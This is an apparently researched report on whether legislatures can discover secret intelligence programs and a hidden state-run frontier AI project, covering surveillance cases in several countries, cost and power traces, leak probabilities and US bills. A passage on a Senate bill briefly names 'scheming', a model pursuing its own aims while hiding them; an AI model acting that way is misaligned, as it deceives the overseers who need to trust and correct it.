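The board's full findings are classified, and its press release named no program. Within weeks, Danish journalists reported what the findings concerned. *Danish military intelligence uses XKEYSCORE to tap cables* (2020) summarizes their reporting: FE was tapping communications cables on Danish soil with the NSA, which had provided a new system that included XKEYSCORE, its software for sorting and searching intercepted traffic. The press traced the tapping back to the 1990s.

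The government suspended FE's head, Lars Findsen, and other officials. In December 2020 Parliament passed a special law to set up a commission of inquiry. A year later the FE Commission (2021) found no grounds to criticize the service or any of the suspended officials, and rejected the claim that FE had misled the board.

The commission probably had better evidence than the board. It saw everything the whistleblowers had given the board, obtained much more from FE and the ministry, and questioned witnesses. Its three members agreed on every conclusion, but it published only a short summary without its reasoning, and the questions the government set it are secret. The full report went to the justice minister, who had to let Parliament's small intelligence committee read it. Other Danish legislators have no way to find out why the commission and the board contradicted each other.

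### Germany: the panel and the inquiry

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, examines the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, partly through its Parliamentary Control Panel, a permanent group of members who meet in secret. The panel dates from 1978, and a 1999 law widened its powers, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2022). The government must keep the panel fully informed about the intelligence services and report events of particular importance. The panel can inspect files, and it can publish an assessment if two thirds of the members present vote to do so.

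The Bundestag can also create a temporary committee of inquiry, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand one. The committee can call witnesses and require the government to produce files. In March 2014, after the Snowden disclosures, the Bundestag set one up to investigate the NSA's activities and the BND's cooperation with the agency.

Much of the inquiry concerned "selectors", the phone numbers, e-mail addresses and other search terms that computers use to pick messages out of intercepted traffic. The NSA gave the BND long lists of them. Hearings established that the BND had failed to filter out some of the selectors aimed at German or European targets, according to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015). The committee asked for the lists, but the government refused because the United States had not agreed. Instead, it let a special investigator read the selectors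 the BND had rejected.

Two opposition parties took the government to court and lost. In its *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the committee was in principle entitled to the lists and that an investigator's summary was no substitute. But it held that the government's interest in secrecy outweighed that right, because foreign services might stop cooperating with Germany. It also ruled that the opposition members of the committee could not sue on their own, since their parties held less than a quarter of the seats in the Bundestag.

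The inquiry did help to uncover the BND's use of its own selectors against targets in European Union and NATO countries. The agency's president and a senior official told the control panel about the practice in mid-October 2015, more than two years after the BND began switching these selectors off in the summer of 2013. Without the inquiry, the panel might have found out even later. Günter Heiß, who supervised the BND from the Chancellery, testified that he came across the agency's own selectors particularly in spring 2015, while officials were sorting out the rejected American ones (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll 128 I*).

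After the panel found out, three of its members and their staff spent four months reviewing a list of about 3,300 targets and examining samples in detail. The panel's *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2016) reported that the BND had no written rules for choosing targets, because it considered the method legally low-risk, and that staff had often relied on individual instructions, some of them only spoken.

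The Bundestag responded in 2016 with a law that regulated this surveillance and permitted much of it. Meister, writing as a critic in *Three years NSA inquiry committee*, called the outcome "a massive upgrade" of mass surveillance. The members of the inquiry could not agree on what they had found, and the governing parties and the opposition wrote separate assessments.

### The United Kingdom: a committee short of staff

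Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and the houses appoint them. The committee oversees the three main agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, along with parts of the Cabinet Office, the Defence Ministry and the Home Office. It may examine operations only under certain conditions, and normally only after they have ended. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from it. The committee cannot publish a report until the Prime Minister has confirmed that nothing in it would harm the agencies' work, though it marks every deletion with asterisks.

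The committee's clearest contribution to public knowledge came in March 2015, when it disclosed that the agencies held "bulk personal datasets", large collections of records about people who were mostly of no interest to them, which analysts searched and linked by computer. The agencies had used such datasets since about 2006. A judicial commissioner had been checking on them since 2010, but Parliament as a whole had never debated them. It is unclear when the committee first learned of them. Its report helped bring about the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which set out the agencies' powers in public law.

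The committee has since complained that it can hardly do its job. Its staff work for the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee oversees. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the Cabinet Office cut the staff from an agreed 15.1 full-time posts to nine, while annual spending by the organizations the committee oversees grew by £3 billion. In May 2025 the committee's chairman, Lord Beamish, spoke of an "oversight crisis". The government has promised more money and staff. Keir Starmer met the committee that July, the first prime minister to do so in more than a decade. Ministers described the meeting as a chance to "reset the relationship" (Cabinet Office's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2025)).

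The committee's remit is also out of date. Its agreement with the Prime Minister has listed the same seven organizations since 2013, but since 2018 the government has moved security work into other departments. Ordinary parliamentary committees oversee those departments but cannot routinely handle secret papers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the science department, which is not on the list.

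It is unclear whether the committee has examined the agencies' use of AI in any depth. It opened an inquiry into cloud technologies in May 2021 and was still receiving evidence in April 2023 or later. It says it needs specialist advisers for new technology but can't recruit them at its present size. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would let the committee summon witnesses and punish officials who mislead it. In reply, Dan Jarvis, the responsible minister, defended the access that existing law was designed to provide (Cabinet Office's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026)).

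### Did stronger powers bring earlier discovery?

| Country and program | How it came out | Time already running | What the legislature did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, police spyware | Answer to a written question, 2022 | At least six years | Held hearings, made recommendations |
| Netherlands, LIMC | Newspaper, 2020 | Eight months | Forced an inquiry |
| Denmark, cable tapping with the NSA | Whistleblower to the oversight board, then the press, 2020 | More than 20 years, by press accounts | Passed a law to set up a commission |
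| Germany, the BND's own selectors | Officials told the control panel, 2015 | Unclear; the BND began stopping it in 2013 | Inspected files, passed a new law |
| United Kingdom, bulk personal datasets | Committee report, 2015 | About nine years | Passed a new law |

In these five cases, stronger legal powers did not bring earlier discovery. The quickest discovery came from reporters, and the Canadian question required no access to secrets. Germany's panel and Denmark's board both had a legal right to be told, but they received information late or, in the Danish board's view, received false information.

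The comparison is rough. Dozens of outsiders received LIMC's reports, so LIMC would probably have come out early in any of these countries, whereas very few people knew about the Danish cables. The table also leaves out programs that nobody has discovered. Strong powers may have prevented abuses that would otherwise have needed discovering.

Legislatures' powers made more difference after a program came to light. German members could read the BND's target list, while Canadian members could not even get the name of the software. Even strong powers tend not to cover the most sensitive material. Norway's EOS Committee may see all the intelligence services' current cases except those that the foreign intelligence service defines as "particularly sensitive information". In 2019 and 2020 it reviewed 19 such cases, several years old, after the service had removed that label.

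Specialist bodies have recently begun to ask about AI without waiting for a scandal. *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (meadowlakeNOW, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the Canadian review agency was studying how security organizations define, use and oversee AI. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Horsley (2026), summarized his review of the AI that his country's two agencies use or plan to use. Like van Popta, these reviewers can ask for everything of a certain kind, but they can also read classified answers.

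### Legislatures without access

India's Parliament has no committee that oversees the intelligence agencies. In July 2021, newspapers reported that someone had selected Indian journalists and politicians as possible targets for the spyware Pegasus. The government would not say whether it had bought the software, and opposition members could do little except disrupt the session. Experts appointed by the Supreme Court found malicious software on five of the 29 phones they examined but could not establish that it was Pegasus, and the court said the government had not cooperated.

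China's National People's Congress has considerable legal powers, including the right to set up committees of investigation, but the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the security services. The full Congress meets for a week or two each year and approves a defense budget for which the government provides almost no detail. No legislator is known to have exposed a secret program.

Outsiders have exposed some programs. In Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch used government purchasing notices and interviews to describe the system in February 2018, about a year and a half after the first public traces of it. In November 2019, journalists published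 leaked police instructions for using it.

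## What traces would a state-run advanced AI project leave?

A government that wanted its own frontier model would have to buy equipment, as the police in Xinjiang did, and also hire people and sign contracts. How much outsiders would notice depends on the kind of project. A new training center needs thousands of builders and as much electricity as a city, while an agency testing a company's unreleased model may need little more than login access.

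### From a new data center to a password

A state-run advanced AI project is a government-directed and government-funded effort to build or adapt frontier models. The government could build its own training center, sign a classified contract for a company to train a model, or secretly train an existing model further. Secretly using a company's unreleased model is a borderline case, because the government doesn't build or change anything, but an agency could gain abilities that Congress doesn't know exist.

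| Trace | Government training center | Classified contract with a company | Secret adaptation of an existing model | Secret use of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Billions to tens of billions of dollars | Hundreds of millions or more | Tens of millions | Perhaps nothing beyond an existing contract |
| Chips | Hundreds of thousands | The company's own | Thousands, for weeks | Those already running the model |
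| Electricity | Hundreds of megawatts or more | Part of the company's total | About 10 megawatts | No visible change |
| Construction | A large site with cooling and power lines | Perhaps a secure hall | A secure room at most | None |
| Staff | Thousands of builders, hundreds of specialists | Engineers with clearances | Dozens | A handful |
| Contracts | Building, power and chip supply | A classified award and subcontracts | A change to an existing contract | A testing or confidentiality agreement |
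| Who could notice | Utilities, neighbors, chip suppliers, satellite companies, appropriators | Executives, engineers, auditors, cleared committee staff | The team and perhaps the model's developer | A few users and company employees |

The NSA's data center in Bluffdale, Utah, is a useful precedent for a government site. It cost roughly $1.5 billion, neighbors could watch its construction, and public documents gave its power demand as 65 megawatts. In 2014 a state committee ordered the town to give the Salt Lake Tribune records of the center's water use. None of this information showed what the computers were doing.

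A large AI data center would be difficult to hide completely. They are visible from the air and give off a lot of heat, and big ones with buried power lines probably don't exist yet, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding computing power equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips on the seabed. This is technically feasible, but technicians have to do a lot of repairs by hand during a large training run. Disguising the center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier, since deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

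Chip sales are another trace. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. They could probably trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for several large secret clusters, though many small buyers probably hold most of them. Counting chips by owner would also miss a secret project that rented chips from a cloud company.

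These studies consider how one country might catch another breaking a treaty. A legislature doesn't command spy satellites, but once it has a reason to ask about a particular building, it can question the utility, the chip supplier and the builders, and a committee can subpoena them.

A classified contract with a company would not leave a new building for legislators to ask about. Congress would pay for it through a classified budget line, and the work could run in data centers the company already uses for other customers. A listed company must publish audited accounts, but US securities law allows exemptions from some record-keeping rules for classified work. In 2006, President Bush authorized the Director of National Intelligence to grant these exemptions. The company's staff would know the most, but they have limited legal protection if they speak up.

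Adapting an existing model is even easier to hide. The public learned about Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for US national security agencies, because the company announced it in June 2025, when agencies were already using the models. An agency that adapted a model with freely downloadable weights on its own computers would not need to tell the developer.

Officials may already have regular access to unreleased models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current practice as, in effect, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. But as of October the administration had not published its rules, so it was unclear which models the rules covered or who could read the rules (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Testing a model for dangerous abilities can require the same access as using those abilities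 on a real target, so a legislator who knew that an agency had access would still have to ask what it was doing with the model.

### The price of a gigawatt

The largest training sites companies planned for 2026 each draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Prices may have changed since, but the midpoint of $55 billion is a reasonable figure to compare with the budget.

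Adapting an existing model costs far less. If an agency rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days at $3 per chip per hour, it would spend $21.6 million. Employing a hundred specialists for a year at $400,000 each would add $40 million, for a total of about $62 million. These assumptions are illustrative, and a very ambitious adaptation could cost several times more.

| Fiscal 2027 request | Amount | One-gigawatt cluster ($55 billion) | Adaptation ($62 million) |
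|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | $81.9 billion | 67% | 0.08% |
| Military Intelligence Program | $50 billion | 110% | 0.12% |
| Classified lines in the regular defense research request | $58.7 billion | 94% | 0.11% |
| Whole defense request | $1.45 trillion | 3.8% | 0.004% |

The government would pay for a gigawatt cluster over several years. Over three years, it would cost about $18 billion a year, or 22% of the National Intelligence Program request. That is about twice the program's growth since fiscal 2025, so the intelligence agencies are probably not building such a cluster from this budget unless they have cut a great deal elsewhere. The Pentagon's classified research budget lines have more room, especially the fast-growing Space Force line, although satellites and missile defense are more likely than AI to explain its growth.

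The Department of Defense is openly asking for $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" on this scale. At Huang's price, that would buy about half a gigawatt, or less if hardened buildings for secret work cost more than ordinary ones.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence rounds the published intelligence total to the nearest $100 million, and the whole adaptation would cost less than that. The project would also cost well under the $200 million ceiling of any one of the contracts the Department signed with four AI companies in 2025.

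Electricity demand differs almost as much. A gigawatt cluster running constantly would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, while the entire Department of Defense used almost 30 in 2006. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so the 10,000 in the example would need about 13, which hundreds of existing data centers could supply.

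A government might be able to hide some clusters between these sizes. Reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a government might secretly generate the 130 megawatts needed for 100,000 H100s. Chips' computing per watt has also been growing about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips three years newer than the H100 would do the same work with about 32 megawatts. But companies keep building larger clusters, so a secret project of a fixed size would fall behind the frontier.

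### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. President Roosevelt started it with money he already controlled, and the Army then paid for it from broad accounts for engineering and war production. By early 1944 the project needed much more money.

On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the government scientist Vannevar Bush told House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin what the Manhattan Project's money was for. Stimson and Bush told four senators in June. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress authorized $800 million for the project that year through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew. When other members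 asked about the money, the leaders answered that it was for the war effort and could not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

Statecraft puts the $800 million at roughly $12 billion in today's money. By the same conversion, the whole project cost about $30 billion, almost exactly what the Department of Defense now wants for its AI Arsenal.

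Senator Harry Truman ran a committee that looked for waste in war spending. In June 1943 he asked Secretary of War Henry Stimson about a huge plant near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was preparing to make plutonium. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. In July Truman wrote privately to a judge in Washington state that he had heard the plant was for a secret weapon of enormous explosive power.

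Truman's committee decided to visit Pasco after all. The War Department refused to allow the visit, as Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) reminded Stimson in a memo. Truman did not get a full briefing until April 1945, after he became president.

Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican, was on the subcommittee that approved the Army's money. In early 1944 he insisted on visiting the project immediately, but Patterson persuaded him not to. A year later, Patterson warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the project's size, its cost, and the lack of official explanation. He also mentioned rumors of great waste and expensive housing. In May 1945 the War Department took Engel and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where about 75,000 people were working on the bomb.

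Members of Congress knew that the Manhattan Project existed and was very expensive, but a few leaders who knew its purpose vouched for it, and the rest accepted this because the country was at war. Congress now has permanent intelligence committees and a law requiring notice of new special access programs. But the eight committee leaders who hear about a waived program could vouch for it to their colleagues in much the same way.

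### How long can thousands of people keep a secret?

Builders, engineers and analysts might reveal a project even if its budget did not. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Grimes tried to calculate how quickly secrets get out this way. In the simplest form of his model, each of N people has a small chance p of exposing the secret in any year, deliberately or by accident. Over t years, the expected number of exposures is N × p × t. The chance of at least one exposure is 1 − exp(−Npt), where exp is the exponential function.

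Grimes estimated p from secrets that had already come out. One was PRISM, the NSA program that collected communications from internet companies and ran for about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people could have revealed PRISM and that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time Snowden did. Putting those numbers into the simple formula gives a p of 3.9 in a million per person per year. Grimes got 4.09 in a million from a slightly more complicated version.

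For 5,000 people over five years, the chance of exposure is about 10% (Npt is about 0.1). For 50,000 people it is about 64%, or 60% in Grimes's version. These figures depend heavily on which past secret is used to estimate p. Grimes also used a scandal over faulty forensic work at the FBI, which he estimated 500 people could have exposed over six years, and that case gives a p 60 times higher.

| People with the secret | Chance of exposure in five years, using PRISM | Chance of exposure in five years, using the FBI case |
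|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 10% | More than 99% |
| 50,000 | 64% | More than 99% |

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". But by his own lower estimate of the chance that any one person leaks in a given year, 1,000 people would have about a 96% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. His estimates imply faster exposure for enormous groups. According to Schneier's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, a faked Moon landing would have come out in 3.7 years.

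The choice of cases also biases p. Every case is a secret that got out, and nobody can count those still kept, so p may be too high. On the other hand, 30,000 was about the size of the NSA's entire staff. Far fewer people probably knew about PRISM, and a smaller group would make p higher. The model also treats everyone alike, although a systems administrator with access to thousands of files is a much greater risk than an electrician who knows only that a building needs a lot of power.

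In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), critics also objected to several equations and called the input values unsupportable. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes's original equations let the total chance of exposure fall over time, which is impossible. The simple formula, which assumes a constant number of people, does not have this error. One critic pointed out that in 1972 statisticians had published methods for handling changing risks.

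Whether the Manhattan Project was exposed depends on what counts as exposure. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) cites more than 1,500 wartime leaks. If about 125,000 people worked on the project for three years, that is roughly four leaks per thousand people per year, a thousand times Grimes's p. In March 1944, the Cleveland Press published an article about the secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. None of the leaks revealed the bomb to the American public before August 1945. Soviet spies infiltrated the project, so Moscow knew far more about it than most of Congress did.

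The model is therefore better for comparing projects than for predicting when one will be exposed. When the risk of exposure is small, ten times as many people means about ten times the risk, which suggests that a team of 100 adapting an AI model is much less likely to be exposed than a workforce of thousands. For Congress to discover a project, the leak must also reach someone who understands it and can prove it.

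### The double black box

A legislator who learns everything officials know about a secret AI system may still not understand why it makes a particular recommendation. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has worked as a White House national security lawyer, calls this problem the "double black box". Secrecy hides the program from the public and most of Congress, and the model's workings may be hard to explain even to people with clearances. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews Deeks's 2025 book on holding the executive accountable for such systems.

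Secrecy can also make the systems worse. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* warns that it can encourage sloppiness and groupthink, because fewer people with different views examine the work. Officials can misunderstand even ordinary software. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* says the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how some NSA surveillance tools worked and described them wrongly to the surveillance court. A committee relying on those officials would have received the same wrong description.

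Deeks expects the public to depend on "surrogates", especially the congressional committees with access to secret programs. A committee can do this job without understanding every calculation inside a model. It can ask how often the model was wrong, on what test data, and what happened when an analyst disagreed with it. The NSA analysts who built SKYNET, the phone-tracking experiment in Pakistan, had figures like these. But test results are less reassuring if conditions in a war differ from those in the tests, and committees would need technical staff to notice the difference.

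### Telling Congress before deployment

In 2023 Deeks suggested in Lawfare that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action. The President would have to approve certain uses, and the executive would have to tell Congress about them. This requirement would help most with secret adaptation and unreleased models, which leave few other traces. It would also repeat a weakness of covert action law if the President could restrict the notice to eight congressional leaders.

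The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would similarly require novel uses of AI to be reported before deployment. However, a training run might not count as deployment, so an agency could spend a year building a model before the requirement applied. The bill also might not cover a model that a military service trained for its own use, because it is about intelligence agencies.

A 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and send Congress a plan for overseeing them. The plan would have to cover risks such as automated AI development and "scheming", in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them. The sponsors also wanted options for government control of superintelligence, including nationalization. Congress might therefore get to debate a state-run project before it began, but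 the bill does not specify what officials would have to report once the project was running.

None of these proposals would require regular reports on a national AI project's computing power, staff, models and errors. Congress could require them in a law creating such a project, as it did for Total Information Awareness in 2003, but it would have to know about the project first.

### The Genesis Mission

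The closest public example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump started by executive order in November 2025. He told the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a single research platform. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) describes contributions from several agencies. In *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the department claims billions of dollars in partnerships between government and industry.

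Genesis is mainly a science program, and nothing public suggests that it is a cover for a secret frontier model. But the Energy Department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so the same platform could support both open and classified research. In July 2025 the Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centers.

The executive order requires the Energy Secretary to report every year on the platform's computing resources, results and partnerships. The report goes to the President, through the science adviser and the budget office. The order does not require the Secretary to send the report to Congress, though committees can ask for a copy.

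Congress controls the money. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, has spent months asking Congress for more funding (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). An official who needs a bigger budget has a good reason to explain the program, and members can demand details in return. Officials who could pay for a small secret project from existing funds would not have that reason to explain it.

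Gil has also denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Scientists who think they are losing grants to an AI program will complain to their representatives, much as McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarm" theory predicts. It is unclear whether auditors have checked the diversion reports. The Energy Department lost its inspector general in the dismissals of January 2025, but GAO could review the spending if a committee asked.

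### Three bills about companies

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals target companies, and a model the government trained and ran itself would probably fall outside at least the original FRONTIER bill.

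The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The main duties apply to "large" developers, which must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. An agency funded by appropriations has no revenue in the ordinary sense. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government."

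A company that trained a model under a classified contract would still have to publish a safety framework covering all its frontier models and hire an outside auditor each year if it met the thresholds. The auditor might come across the secret model, although the company could argue that a model used only inside a classified facility was never "made available or used" in commerce. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and one that spent $1 billion on AI might also count as a large developer, even though the government supplied the money.

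The 30-day adaptation in the earlier example would take roughly 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold, but the bill also counts the computing used to train the original model. The adapted model could therefore count as a frontier model while the agency that adapted it did not count as a developer. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and it is unclear whether her version keeps these definitions.

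Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 to oversee what a news release carried by Targeted News Service called the "most dangerous" AI development. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a licensing system that requires a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company that shared a model only with an intelligence agency might not need approval, depending on whether the bill treats such sharing as a release.

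The SAFE AI Act looks more useful for finding unreleased models. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The evaluators could notice a model built for a secret customer, unless the company kept classified work in a separate facility closed to them. But they would work for the executive branch, so Congress would learn what they found only if the law required them to report it or a committee asked.

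The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from "frontier labs," but does not mention models that agencies train or run themselves. The draft is still open to changes, so the bill's sponsors could add those models and require reports on them to the intelligence and defense committees. Even then, most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for an agency to adapt a model many times.
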